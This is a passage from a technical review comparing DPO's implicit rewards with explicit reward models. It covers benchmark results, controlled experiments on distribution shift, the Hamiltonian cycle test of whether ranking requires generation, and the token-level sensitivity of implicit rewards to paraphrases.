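The three Qwen1.5 chat models gained between 25 and 36 points on the benchmark's Chat category when the reference model was left out. Their developers say they used DPO but don't name the reference model. The benchmark may have used the wrong reference model for them, in which case its scores understate how good their implicit rewards are.

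### Rewards for preferences stated in the prompt

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 newer model configurations on a different skill, adjusting the ranking to what a particular user wants. Each of the benchmark's 1,097 instances contains four responses to the same question in different styles, and for each response a prompt that makes it the most suitable one. Each prompt also has two paraphrases. In one instance, the question is what armed robbery means. A terse, formal definition suits a user preparing legal documents, and a long, chatty explanation suits one planning a safety workshop for teenagers.

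Zhou and Li report two kinds of accuracy. Pairwise accuracy compares the suitable response with each of the other three in turn, so guessing gives 50%. Best-of-four accuracy counts a success only if the suitable response gets the highest reward, so guessing gives 25%. A reward that ignored the prompt would score the same as guessing on both measures, because each response is suitable for one prompt and unsuitable for the other three.

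| Model | Reward | Pairwise accuracy (chance 50%) | Best-of-four accuracy (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | explicit | 70.0 | 49.2 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | explicit | 62.7 | 39.3 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | implicit | 55.4 | 31.1 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | implicit | 54.5 | 29.9 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | explicit | 50.0 | 25.2 |

The two DPO models are only about 5 points above chance on both measures. Skywork, the best explicit model, is 20 points above chance on the first and 24 on the second. RM-Mistral-7B scores no better than chance, although it scored higher than every DPO model on RewardBench. Either its scores don't depend on the stated preference or there was an error when it was run.

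The benchmark is narrow because language models wrote all the prompts and responses, and the responses to a question differ mainly in style. A low score therefore means that the reward is insensitive to requests about style, but doesn't show whether it ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Zhou and Li also didn't check whether a better score leads to a better policy.

### Why leaderboards do not isolate the type of reward

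Skywork and the Tulu 3 DPO model compute scores differently, but Skywork also started from Qwen3 and the Tulu model from Llama 3.1, and their developers used different preference data. Skywork was trained to rank responses, whereas developers usually train a DPO model to write them and get its implicit reward as a by-product.

Training data alone can change scores substantially. Zephyr-7B-alpha and Zephyr-7B-beta differ only in how their developers filtered UltraFeedback, but alpha scores 74.3% on RewardBench's Safety section and beta scores 61.0%. Developers also commonly train explicit reward models for one pass through the data and DPO models for more than one, according to Lambert and colleagues.

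Zhou and Li's comparison of the two Tulu 3 models is fairer because both models share a base model. The explicit reward model leads by 7.3 points in pairwise accuracy and 8.2 in best-of-four accuracy. But the two may also differ in their training pairs or procedure. Skywork, another explicit model, leads the explicit Tulu model by the same 7.3 points in pairwise accuracy, so two explicit models can differ just as much.

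### The controlled comparison

Lin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward from the same language models on the same data. They used instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, and trained each model on one of three datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, or Chatbot Arena, which has 22,000 conversations where people chose between two chatbots' answers.

They tested every model on held-out pairs from its own training dataset and on pairs from five others: the two remaining training datasets, Nectar (a large chat dataset ranked by GPT-4), WebGPT (answers to questions from a Reddit forum), and a set of summaries of Reddit posts. They trained the explicit models for one pass at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, and the DPO models for two passes at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ with β = 0.03. The table gives accuracies averaged over three random seeds.

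| Language model | Training data | Same dataset, implicit | Same dataset, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Arena | 74.6 | 75.3 | 59.2 | 62.2 |
| Gemma-2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8 | 70.8 | 59.7 | 64.1 |
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 74.8 | 77.5 | 62.0 | 65.6 |
| Gemma-7B | Arena | 81.2 | 79.1 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-7B | HH-RLHF | 75.3 | 71.7 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
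| Gemma-7B | UltraFeedback | 79.9 | 82.5 | 67.7 | 69.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Arena | 81.1 | 78.8 | 62.6 | 64.6 |
| Mistral-7B | HH-RLHF | 70.7 | 72.3 | 63.2 | 68.1 |
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 81.7 | 81.6 | 66.4 | 69.2 |

On new pairs from the training dataset, the two kinds of reward are about equally accurate. The nine implicit scores average 76.7% and the nine explicit scores average 76.6%. On the other datasets, the averages are 63.5% for implicit rewards and 66.3% for explicit ones, and the explicit reward is more accurate in every row. The change is clearest for Gemma-7B trained on HH-RLHF, where the implicit reward is 3.6 points more accurate than the explicit reward on HH-RLHF but 2.0 points less accurate on the other datasets.

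Lin and colleagues also found that the explicit model outperformed the implicit one in 52.4% of comparisons on the training dataset and 95.2% of those on other datasets.

Results on individual test sets, which the paper gives only for Gemma-2B, are less one-sided. In the table below, a positive number means the explicit reward was more accurate, and an asterisk marks the training dataset.

| Training data | UltraFeedback | HH-RLHF | WebGPT | Summaries | Nectar | Arena |
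|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | −0.8 | +1.8 | +0.4 | +3.5 | −1.0 | +1.3* |
| HH-RLHF | +3.8 | −0.3* | −0.1 | −1.3 | +5.0 | +4.7 |
| UltraFeedback | +3.5* | +1.2 | +4.9 | +1.8 | +4.3 | +3.2 |

The explicit reward ranks responses more accurately in 11 of the 15 comparisons on unfamiliar datasets, or 73%. The 95.2% figure therefore seems to count averages over several test sets, where a few small losses don't show. It shows that the explicit reward is usually better overall under a distribution shift, not that it will be better on nearly any given dataset.

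Lin and colleagues suggest that the gap between the two rewards is largest when the distribution shift is heavy, as in the move from HH-RLHF to Nectar or Arena. But the explicit reward does less well relative to the implicit reward in the move from HH-RLHF to summaries, even though that is a bigger change of task. Nectar also takes some of its prompts from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, so for models trained on those two datasets, the responses and labels may shift more than the prompts.

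### Prompt shift and response shift

A new dataset usually changes both the prompts and the responses. Lin and colleagues separated the two in a second experiment with Gemma-2B.

To test prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles. The same group of people labelled both sets, so the labelling standards should have stayed roughly constant. To test response shift, they trained on UltraFeedback and kept its validation prompts, but generated new responses with Llama 3 8B Instruct and a version of Llama 3 8B trained with iterative DPO. GPT-4 then labelled the new pairs using UltraFeedback's original protocol.

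The explicit reward was more accurate in both tests, so either kind of shift alone is enough to give it the advantage, at least for this small model. Developers face response shift whenever they label a policy's own output. When Lin and colleagues labelled output this way with each reward, the explicit reward's labels also produced the better policy.

Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO outperformed PPO on news articles. This doesn't contradict the prompt-shift result, because they evaluated summaries that the policies themselves wrote.

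### How large the gap is

Lin and colleagues report that under distribution shift, the implicit reward is less accurate than the explicit one by 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The shift itself lowers the accuracy of both much more, by 13.2 points for the implicit reward and 10.3 for the explicit one in the main experiment. The largest gap between the two rewards in the tables is 5.0 points, so the 7-point gap must come from a comparison that the paper doesn't list separately.

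The implicit reward mislabels an average of 36.5% of unfamiliar pairs and the explicit reward 33.7%, a gap of 2.8 points. Random guessing would mislabel 50%, so the implicit reward loses about a sixth of the explicit reward's advantage over guessing.

The range of achievable accuracy may also be narrower than it looks, because raters often disagree with each other. Lambert and colleagues put the maximum accuracy for some older human-labelled test sets at 60% to 70%. On those sets, 3 points are a considerable part of the difference between chance and the maximum.

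Random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the gap, which is larger than the sum of the two scores' standard deviations in eight of the nine rows of the main table. The exception is Gemma-7B trained on Arena, where the gap is 1.0 point and the standard deviations are 1.4 and 3.1.

Both sets of results for Gemma-2B favour the explicit reward, but by different amounts, especially after training on Arena. Averaging the individual test sets gives gaps of 0.8, 2.4 and 3.1 points for the three training datasets, while the table of averages implies 3.0, 4.4 and 3.6. The individual results may come from a single seed.

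### Training settings and model size

Lin and colleagues chose the training settings that gave Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B the highest accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, then used those settings for all the other models and datasets. For DPO, they tried three learning rates, three values of β and one to three passes through the data. For the explicit models, they tried three learning rates and the same numbers of passes.

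This treats the two methods fairly on UltraFeedback, but the results hardly distinguish the settings. The listed DPO accuracies range from 78.1% to 80.5%, and the winning setting beat another, which used three passes and β = 0.1, by only 0.1 points. Differences this small could easily be noise.

Two settings with equal accuracy on familiar pairs may differ on unfamiliar ones, and β, for one, probably affects generalization. The experiments don't show whether another β would have narrowed the gap, or how much of the gap came from the second pass through the data, which only the DPO models had. A hyperparameter search that used some unfamiliar pairs for validation, with the final test sets kept separate, could answer both questions.

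The other open question is model size, since the experiments stop at 7 billion parameters. In the Gemma family, the average gap on other datasets shrinks from 3.7 points at 2 billion parameters to 1.4 at 7 billion, which could mean that the type of reward matters less in larger models. But Mistral-7B, which is about as large as the bigger Gemma, has a gap of 3.2 points. Two sizes from one family are too few to establish a trend, and Lin and colleagues warn that other sizes may behave differently.

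Their training data also left out code and mathematical reasoning, and covered only English.

### Comparisons that favour the implicit reward

In the same paper, Lin and colleagues tested their Gemma-2B models on RewardBench's four main sections. After training on Arena, the implicit reward did better, averaging 60.1% to the explicit reward's 56.3%. Most of that lead came from Reasoning, where the implicit reward scored 73.6% and the explicit reward 62.0%. But the explicit reward was ahead by 6.9 points after training on HH-RLHF and by 5.7 points after training on UltraFeedback.

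Lin and colleagues call the Arena result surprising and suggest that the amount of chat in RewardBench may explain it. That would account for the lead in the Chat section but not for the larger lead in Reasoning. The implicit rewards may also have been tested on only a sample of the benchmark, so their scores are less certain than they look. Each implicit score corresponds to a whole number of pairs out of 96, 128, 192 or 368, depending on the section, while the full sections have between 358 and 1,431 pairs.

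A second comparison on matched data favours the implicit reward more consistently. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark in which style doesn't indicate which response is better. In most sections, GPT-4o wrote both responses, and the rejected one contains an error that can be as small as one word. In one example, the correct response says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one says quantum entanglement. Each response comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting.

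They tested models from the Tulu 2.5 series, whose developers had trained both an explicit reward model and a DPO model on each of several preference datasets. The reference model was Tulu 2 13B, so these models are nearly twice as large as the largest that Lin and colleagues used.

| Score | HH-RLHF | StackExchange | Nectar | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | 62.1 | 59.9 | 58.8 | 57.5 |
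| Explicit reward | 60.1 | 56.9 | 54.1 | 52.2 |
| DPO policy's likelihood, no reference model | 54.4 | 53.6 | 44.6 | 47.8 |

The implicit reward is more accurate on all four training datasets, by 2.0 to 5.3 points. Lin and colleagues found a gap of about the same size in favor of the explicit reward. Liu and colleagues conclude that DPO models have more potential as reward models than people had assumed. They attribute the implicit reward's advantage to the reference model, because accuracy falls by 6 to 14 points without it.

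That explanation is incomplete. Removing the reference model turns the implicit reward into a plain likelihood, which RewardBench had already shown to be a worse score. This doesn't explain why the implicit reward beats an explicit one, which doesn't use a reference model.

The evidence is also weaker than four wins out of four suggest. All the scores are low, and the benchmark has only 1,327 prompts. The chat category has just 129 of them but counts for a quarter of the average. Sampling error could shift a score by about 1.6 points, so the 2-point lead on HH-RLHF could be chance, although the larger leads are less likely to be. The comparison uses existing models, without repeating the training with different seeds or tuning each kind of reward for accuracy.

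The wider RM-Bench results give little support to the idea that implicit rewards are less influenced by style than explicit ones. When the wrong response has the more elaborate style, Tulu 2 DPO 13B is right only 37.7% of the time, worse than many explicit models. SOLAR reaches 69.4% on those pairs but only 57.5% when the correct response is the more elaborate one, so it seems to be biased towards plain text.

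A more likely reason for the disagreement is that the two papers test different things. Lin and colleagues mostly used ordinary preference pairs, in which the two responses differ in many ways, while the responses in an RM-Bench pair often differ in only a few decisive words. Razin and colleagues trace much of the implicit reward's weakness to its dependence on individual tokens, but that dependence could help on RM-Bench pairs. The models in the two comparisons also differ in size, base model and training procedure. Separating these explanations would require testing matched models of several sizes on both kinds of pairs.

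## The Hamiltonian cycle test and the claim that generating is harder than judging

One explanation for the gap that Lin and colleagues measured is that a DPO model must both score responses and generate them, while an explicit reward model only has to score them. Recognizing a good answer is often easier than producing one, so if a DPO model could learn to judge answers only by learning to write them, one would expect its rankings to be worse.

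Researchers have applied this idea both to how well DPO policies write and to how accurately implicit rewards rank responses. Most of the evidence for it concerns writing, while the main evidence against it concerns ranking.

### Why reinforcement learning should have no advantage

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, started from a puzzle about RLHF. The reward model's scores can't contain more information about human preferences than the pairs it learned from, and the policy's new responses add none because no person judges them. DPO learns from the pairs directly, so it should do at least as well as RLHF.

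They proved that the two procedures reach the same policy if optimization is exact and the explicit reward model can express exactly the rewards that the policies define. To test this in practice, they trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using about 93,000 human preference pairs.

Both procedures used the DPO loss, so only the training data differed. Offline DPO used the human pairs. For online DPO, a policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and an explicit reward model, trained on the same human pairs, ranked them. The highest- and lowest-ranked summaries for each post became a new training pair.

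With GPT-4o as judge, online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's, and the gap was roughly the same across training set sizes. A round of online DPO also improved policies already trained with offline DPO, even though it added no human judgements.

Swamy and colleagues then tested several simpler explanations for online DPO's advantage. Extra training steps didn't account for it, because a second pass of offline DPO didn't close the gap. Nearly tripling the number of model-written pairs barely changed the win rate, which counts against the idea that more samples make optimization easier. Online DPO also still helped when all the original pairs came from a single policy, so its advantage doesn't depend on the reward model having more varied data.

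### Simple rewards and complicated policies

Their own explanation is that the reward behind the preferences is often simpler than the policy that maximizes it. Their example is a maze. Judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the goal without passing through a wall, but finding one requires knowing which way to turn at every point.

Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones. An explicit reward model may therefore find a simple reward that fits the preference pairs, and reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards. DPO searches among all policies, so it needs more data to find a good one. With unlimited data, the difference should disappear.

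For summarization, Swamy and colleagues found some evidence that judging is easier than generating. When they used explicit reward models to pick the best of several summaries, models much smaller than the policy did about as well as models of the same size, and larger models did no better. But noise in the human labels could produce the same result by limiting what any reward model can learn.

A stronger test is to remove the difference in difficulty and see whether online DPO loses its advantage. They did this in two ways:

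- **Two-word summaries.** With so little to write, generating a summary should be about as easy as judging one. Online DPO improved the win rate by only about 1 point at best.
- **Word overlap.** They replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary. To judge by this score, a model has to know the reference summary, and then it could simply write it out. Online DPO brought no improvement, although a second pass of offline DPO still raised the score slightly.

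Both results fit the hypothesis, but each has another possible explanation. Two-word summaries can vary much less in wording, so new summaries differ less from those in the training data. A reward model that hasn't memorized the reference summaries can't apply ROUGE-L well, so the second result may only show that a poor reward model doesn't help.

### From writing to ranking

These experiments compare policies, but Swamy and colleagues also compared the rewards themselves. They trained an explicit reward, the usual DPO reward and a "local" reward, which is the policy's log-probability with no reference model in training or scoring. The explicit reward predicted held-out preferences best, followed by the local reward and then the DPO reward.

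The explicit reward was also better at choosing the best of many new summaries. The summaries the DPO reward chose were still better than the DPO policy's average output.

Swamy and colleagues explain the difference by noting that, in the ideal policy, the probability of the next token depends on the rewards of all the responses that could follow it. In reinforcement learning, this kind of forward-looking value is called a Q-function. To learn it, a model has to predict partway through an answer where each continuation could lead. An explicit reward model scores the finished answer, so it doesn't have to look ahead. They therefore argue that learning the implicit reward is as hard as learning the policy.

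However, the training settings may account for some of the difference. The explicit models had ten times the learning rate and half the batch size of the other two, so they also received twice as many updates in their single pass through the data. The low learning rate made DPO perform better, but Swamy and colleagues don't say they chose it for ranking accuracy. Lin and colleagues, who did tune for ranking accuracy, found almost no average gap on new pairs from the training dataset.

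*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 workshop paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, applies the hypothesis to implicit rewards, attributing their weaker generalization to DPO learning to generate rather than to discriminate. It also reports that a model needs more capacity to fit the DPO objective, which suggests that the learning task is harder.

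The paper's other explanation is that learning from token probabilities is inefficient because vocabularies are large and contain many rare tokens. Its proposed fix is to remove the log-softmax, which turns the model's raw token scores into log-probabilities. Without it, raising one token's score does not have to lower the probabilities of the others. But the reward is then not a log-ratio of response probabilities, so the link between reward and policy in the DPO derivation no longer holds.

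Limited capacity can't be the whole explanation for the gap, though it might explain one in small models. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward on chat data, using models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Both kinds ranked more than 99% of the training pairs correctly on average, but the implicit rewards were less accurate on new chat pairs.

### How a poor generator can rank well

Razin and colleagues challenge the assumption that a DPO model has to generate correct answers in order to recognize them. They consider tasks where every answer is either correct or incorrect. A reward is a verifier with margin δ if it scores every correct answer at least δ higher than every incorrect one. They prove that an implicit reward can meet this condition even if the policy's total probability of giving a correct answer is at most

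exp(δ/β) times the reference model's probability of giving one.

The proof constructs such a policy by applying the DPO derivation's formula for the best policy to a reward of δ for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones. The formula multiplies the probability of every correct answer by exp(δ/β), then divides all the probabilities by Z, which is above 1 here. The implicit rewards are

- δ − β log Z for every correct answer
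- −β log Z for every incorrect answer.

The difference is exactly δ. The probability of a correct answer grows by less than the factor exp(δ/β), because dividing by Z can only lower it.

Suppose the reference model gives a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, β is 0.1 and the margin is 1. The factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the new policy is correct about once in 45 million attempts. It's still useless for producing answers, but its implicit reward ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one.

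Because the factor doesn't depend on the length of the prompt, Razin and colleagues can extend the result to problems of growing size. They call a model an efficient generator if its chance of being correct falls no faster than the inverse of a polynomial in the prompt's length, so a manageable number of attempts will usually produce a correct answer. If the reference model isn't an efficient generator, the policy's implicit reward can be a verifier even if the policy isn't an efficient generator either.

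However, a large margin with a small β can require good generation. In the construction, the odds of a correct answer grow by a factor of exactly exp(δ/β), the smallest growth that the definition of a verifier allows. With β = 0.01 and a margin of 1, that factor would be about 10⁴³, and the policy in the example would answer correctly almost every time. But reward accuracy only requires the correct answer to score higher by any amount, and at β = 0.01, a margin of 0.01 multiplies the odds by only 2.7.

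### Testing the claim on Hamiltonian cycles

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some of them. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route along the edges that visits every vertex exactly once and returns to the start. One can check a proposed cycle by looking up each step in the list of edges. Finding a cycle is much harder in general, and no known algorithm does it efficiently for all large graphs. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no such algorithm exists.

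Razin and colleagues generated random ten-vertex graphs, each with at least one Hamiltonian cycle. Each prompt listed a graph's vertices and edges. The chosen response was an ordering of the vertices that forms a Hamiltonian cycle, and the rejected response was an ordering that doesn't. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from Pythia-1B on 1,000 such pairs and tested them on 200 more, using three random seeds. They also had the implicit reward model write one answer to each prompt.

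| | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Accuracy on test pairs | 0.980 | 0.993 |
| Correct cycles generated | not applicable | 0 |

The implicit reward ranked the test pairs slightly more accurately than the explicit one, but the model behind it wrote no correct cycles, even for the training graphs. The difference in test accuracy is only two or three pairs out of 200, so it doesn't show that implicit rewards are better at this task. Other graph sizes, edge densities, learning rates and values of β gave similar results.

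A model could do this without looking ahead. Suppose the reference model ends its response after the tenth vertex with probability 0.9. Training could leave every earlier token probability unchanged and teach the model to check the finished list. If the list is a valid cycle, the model still stops with probability 0.9, but otherwise it stops with probability 0.33. Valid lists then have an implicit reward of zero and invalid ones a reward of about −β. The implicit reward ranks valid lists above invalid ones, but the model is no more likely to write a valid list than before.

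This model wouldn't meet the strict definition of a verifier, because it would also give high rewards to responses that continue past the tenth vertex. But it would rank every pair in the test correctly. The experiment doesn't show whether Pythia learned something like this.

### Limits of the proof and the experiment

The theorem shows that a policy with the right properties exists, but not that training will find it or how many preference pairs that would take. Swamy and colleagues claim that a simple reward takes fewer examples to learn than a complicated policy. Their March 2025 paper predates the objection, but they could accept the theorem and still maintain that implicit rewards need more data.

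The Hamiltonian cycle experiment shows that ordinary training can produce an accurate implicit reward without a good generator. It reveals little about how much data this takes, because the implicit and explicit rewards were both close to perfect after training on 1,000 pairs. Repeating the experiment with much smaller training sets could show whether the explicit reward becomes accurate with fewer pairs.

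The ranking task may also be easier than fully checking a cycle. In the main setting, the graphs have an average of 17 of the 45 possible edges. A valid cycle has edges between all ten pairs of consecutive vertices, while a random ordering has edges between about four. If the rejected responses were close to random, a model could usually pick the correct response by checking only a few pairs.

The evidence that the model can't generate cycles is also limited, because it made only one attempt per prompt, or 1,200 for each seed. Guessing vertex orders at random would find a particular cycle about once in 181,000 attempts. The model produced no correct cycles in the sample, but training could still have made them many times more likely, which the theorem allows.

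Most preference data is very different from graph problems. Every response here consists of the same ten numbers, so the experiment never tested the reward models on good answers in unfamiliar words. It is a clean test of whether a model must be able to generate good answers to rank them, but it leaves out the conditions in which Razin and colleagues think implicit rewards are weakest.

### What this leaves of the hypothesis

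The results rule out the strongest version of the hypothesis, that an implicit reward can rank answers well only if the policy can write them. Learning to rank through token probabilities may still take more data or a larger model. The held-out comparison by Swamy and colleagues and the capacity finding of *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* are consistent with this weaker version, but neither shows that the difficulty of generation is the cause.

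The explanation for why DPO policies write worse still largely holds. A policy that solves one problem in 45 million attempts is bad at generating answers, even if its implicit reward ranks them well.

Razin and colleagues accept that the difference in difficulty between generating and judging may help explain why RLHF produces better policies than DPO. They reject it only as an explanation for the lower accuracy of implicit rewards, which they attribute to reliance on individual tokens. They add that this reliance could be another reason DPO policies generate worse text.

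## The paraphrase tests and the reliance on individual tokens

If implicit rewards can rank answers that the policy can't write, their lower accuracy must have another cause, which Razin and colleagues identify as sensitivity to wording. When training raises the explicit reward for one response, it usually also raises the reward for responses with a similar meaning, but the implicit reward for a paraphrase may not rise and can even fall.

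### What one training step does to an unseen response

As in the first section, h is a hidden representation, u is the explicit model's learned vector, and U is the implicit model's unembedding matrix. U has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's raw score is the inner product of its row with h.

Suppose a training step uses the pair (x, y⁺, y⁻). Razin and colleagues calculated how this step changes the reward of some other response y′ to a prompt x′. To keep the formulas readable, they held the backbone fixed, so that training changes only u or U. For an explicit model, the change is

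Δr(x′, y′) = η · g · ⟨ h(x′, y′), h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻) ⟩.

Here η is the learning rate, and g = σ( r(x, y⁻) − r(x, y⁺) ) is the pair's weight, which has the same form as in DPO. The inner product is positive when the new response's representation is more closely aligned with the chosen response's representation than with the rejected one's. The words of the new response affect the inner product only through its representation. Since representations are known to encode meaning, a paraphrase of the chosen response should gain reward along with the original.

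The formula for an implicit model compares the two responses token by token. Write c′ₖ for the context of the k-th token of y′, meaning the prompt x′ and all the earlier tokens of the response. Write cₗ⁺ and cₗ⁻ for the context of the l-th token of the chosen and the rejected response. Apart from terms of order η², which are tiny at normal learning rates, the change is

Δr̂(x′, y′) = η · g · β² · { Σ over k, l of ρₖₗ(y⁺) · ⟨ h(c′ₖ), h(cₗ⁺) ⟩ − Σ over k, l of ρₖₗ(y⁻) · ⟨ h(c′ₖ), h(cₗ⁻) ⟩ }.

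The factor β appears squared because it scales both the reward and the size of the update. The inner products again measure similarity, this time between contexts. What is new is the coefficient ρ, which multiplies each of them. For a training response v, whose l-th token has the context cₗ, it is

ρₖₗ(v) = 1[ y′ₖ = vₗ ] − π( y′ₖ | cₗ ) − π( vₗ | c′ₖ ) + Σ over tokens t of π( t | c′ₖ ) · π( t | cₗ ).

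It has four parts:

- 1[ y′ₖ = vₗ ] is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise.
- π( y′ₖ | cₗ ) is the probability that the model would put the new response's token in the training response's context.
- π( vₗ | c′ₖ ) is the probability of the reverse, the training response's token in the new response's context.
- The sum measures how similar the model's predictions are in the two contexts. It equals the chance that two tokens, one drawn from each context, are the same.

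If the tokens match, ρ is positive, and similarity to the chosen response raises the reward, as in an explicit model. If they differ, ρ can be negative, in which case similarity to the chosen response lowers the reward. This is most likely when each token would have fitted well in the other's place, which is typical of synonyms. It happens because the token probabilities at each position sum to one, so an update that makes "yes" more likely has to make other words less likely.

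### A one-token example

Suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and the vocabulary has only four words. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4, "certainly" 0.3, "no" 0.2 and "never" 0.1. In the training pair, "yes" is the chosen response and "no" the rejected one. We want to know how training on this pair changes the probabilities of "certainly" and "never" for the same prompt.

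All the contexts are now the same, and we can set the inner product of h with itself to 1. The sum in the formula for ρ is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. Comparing "certainly" with the chosen response gives

ρ = 0 − 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.3 = −0.4,

and comparing it with the rejected response gives

ρ = 0 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.3 = −0.2.

The difference is −0.2, so "certainly" loses reward. The table shows the result for all four words, in units of ηgβ² for the implicit reward and ηg for the explicit one. The representations are invented, with words of agreement pointing in one direction and words of disagreement in the other.

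| Response | Probability | Change in implicit reward | Representation of the response | Change in explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" (chosen) | 0.4 | +0.8 | (1, 0) | +2.0 |
| "certainly" | 0.3 | −0.2 | (0.9, 0.3) | +1.8 |
| "no" (rejected) | 0.2 | −1.2 | (−1, 0) | −2.0 |
| "never" | 0.1 | −0.2 | (−0.9, 0.3) | −1.8 |

The explicit reward now ranks "certainly" above "never", although neither word was in the training pair. The implicit rewards of the two words have fallen by the same amount, so they're still tied. Both fell because "yes" was initially more probable than "no". If "no" had been more probable, both would have risen equally.

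### A proof for unseen tokens

The tie is an instance of a general result, which Razin and colleagues call Theorem 2. It rests on three assumptions:

- The hidden representations stay fixed, so training changes only u or U.
- Every training response is one token long.
- Both kinds of model are able to rank every training pair correctly.

The test responses are also single tokens, and none appears as a response in the training data. If the learning rate is small enough, gradient descent brings the training loss of both models to zero. But the implicit reward's accuracy on the test pairs stays at exactly 50% throughout training, regardless of the representations or the initial values of U.

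The proof starts from the log-probability of a one-token response, which is its raw score minus a normalizing term. That term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the reward margin. This leaves the difference between the two raw scores, minus the same difference in the reference model. A training pair changes only the rows of U for its own two tokens. The rows for unseen tokens never change, so their raw scores still equal those of the reference model, and the margin between two unseen tokens is zero.

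The explicit model has no separate parameters for each token. Its vector u gradually turns towards the direction that separates the chosen from the rejected training responses by the widest margin. After enough training, the model correctly ranks every test pair that this direction ranks correctly. The number of such pairs depends on the backbone, so if its representations don't separate good unseen responses from bad ones, the explicit model has no guarantee either.

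The first two assumptions are unrealistic. Developers also train the backbone, which adds terms to both formulas, and these terms depend on the network's architecture. A long response consists mostly of common tokens that occur somewhere in the training data, so real test responses are rarely as unfamiliar as the theorem requires.

### New prompts with familiar responses

Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, had reached a more favourable conclusion from almost the same assumptions. They also studied one-token responses and a fixed backbone, but varied the prompts and kept the responses the same.

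Their example is a dataset of statements that fit or don't fit a personality trait. For the trait "risk-averse", one fitting statement is that the speaker would rather play it safe than take bigger risks for bigger gains. The prompt asks whether the model would say a given statement, and DPO trains it to answer "Yes" to fitting statements and "No" to the others.

Im and Li derived how quickly the reward margin m′ of a new pair grows. Up to a constant, the rate is the average over the training pairs i of

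β² · σ(−mᵢ) · sᵢ · ⟨ h(x′), h(xᵢ) ⟩,

where mᵢ is the reward margin of the training pair and sᵢ measures whether the two pairs share responses. If both have the same chosen and the same rejected token, s is 2. If the two tokens have swapped roles, it is −2. If the pairs have no token in common, it is 0, and training on one has no effect on the margin of the other. That last case is the one in Theorem 2.

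When the answers are always "Yes" and "No", s is never zero, and the outcome depends on how similar the prompts are. A new risk-averse statement is represented similarly to the risk-averse training statements, so the margin of "Yes" over "No" grows. The implicit reward generalizes to new prompts through hidden representations, much as an explicit reward generalizes to new responses.

Im and Li turned this into a guarantee. They assumed the prompts form K pairs of clusters, one pair for each trait, with Q training examples per cluster. They also assumed that the clusters are tight, that different traits point in perpendicular directions, and that no token serves as a response for too many clusters. Under these assumptions, with high probability, a finite amount of training ranks all the training pairs correctly, and the error rate on new prompts is at most 2KQ² · exp(−Q^(1/4)/6).

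The formula is useful for its direction, since the error falls with more examples per trait and rises with more traits. It says little about datasets of realistic size. Even with a single trait, the bound drops below 100% only when Q exceeds 5 billion. (This is a simplified version, and Im and Li also derive a tighter one.)

They tested the trend by training all the parameters of Llama 2 7B on 1 to 16 traits. With fewer traits, the reward margins grew faster on both training statements and new ones. They also checked the assumption about directions. After they subtracted what all the representations have in common, the representations of statements for different traits were close to perpendicular on average.

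For longer responses, Im and Li found a formula that depends on the same factors as ρ: whether tokens recur, how probable each token is in the other's context, and how similar the predictions are. They didn't obtain a guarantee for that case, which they describe as much harder.

### Eight phrases of agreement and disagreement

Razin and colleagues used the same collection of statements to test the effect of changing the responses' wording. They trained on 80 statements about agreeableness and tested on 40. The chosen responses expressed agreement and the rejected ones disagreement, each in one of four handwritten phrases. After training, the researchers replaced these phrases with new ones of similar meaning.

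| | Agreement (chosen) | Disagreement (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | "A truthful reply is yes", "In my view, the answer is yes", and both with "sure" | "Considering the statement, I say no", "My judgement: no", and both with "never" |
| Paraphrase | "My response would be certainly", and the same with "absolutely" | "I lean toward not really", and the same with "nope" |

They trained both kinds of reward model from four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, with three random seeds each, and updated all the parameters. Both kinds ranked the original phrases perfectly on the training and test statements. On the paraphrases, the explicit rewards were still 100% accurate, but the implicit rewards were only 2.2% accurate on the training statements and 1.9% on the test statements. Other learning rates and values of β gave similar results.

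Before any preference training, the backbones' representations evidently already contained the information needed to generalize to the paraphrases. Razin and colleagues took these representations of the original phrases and found the direction that best separates agreement from disagreement. The same direction ranked all of the paraphrased pairs correctly in the instruction-tuned models, and about 97% of them in the base models.

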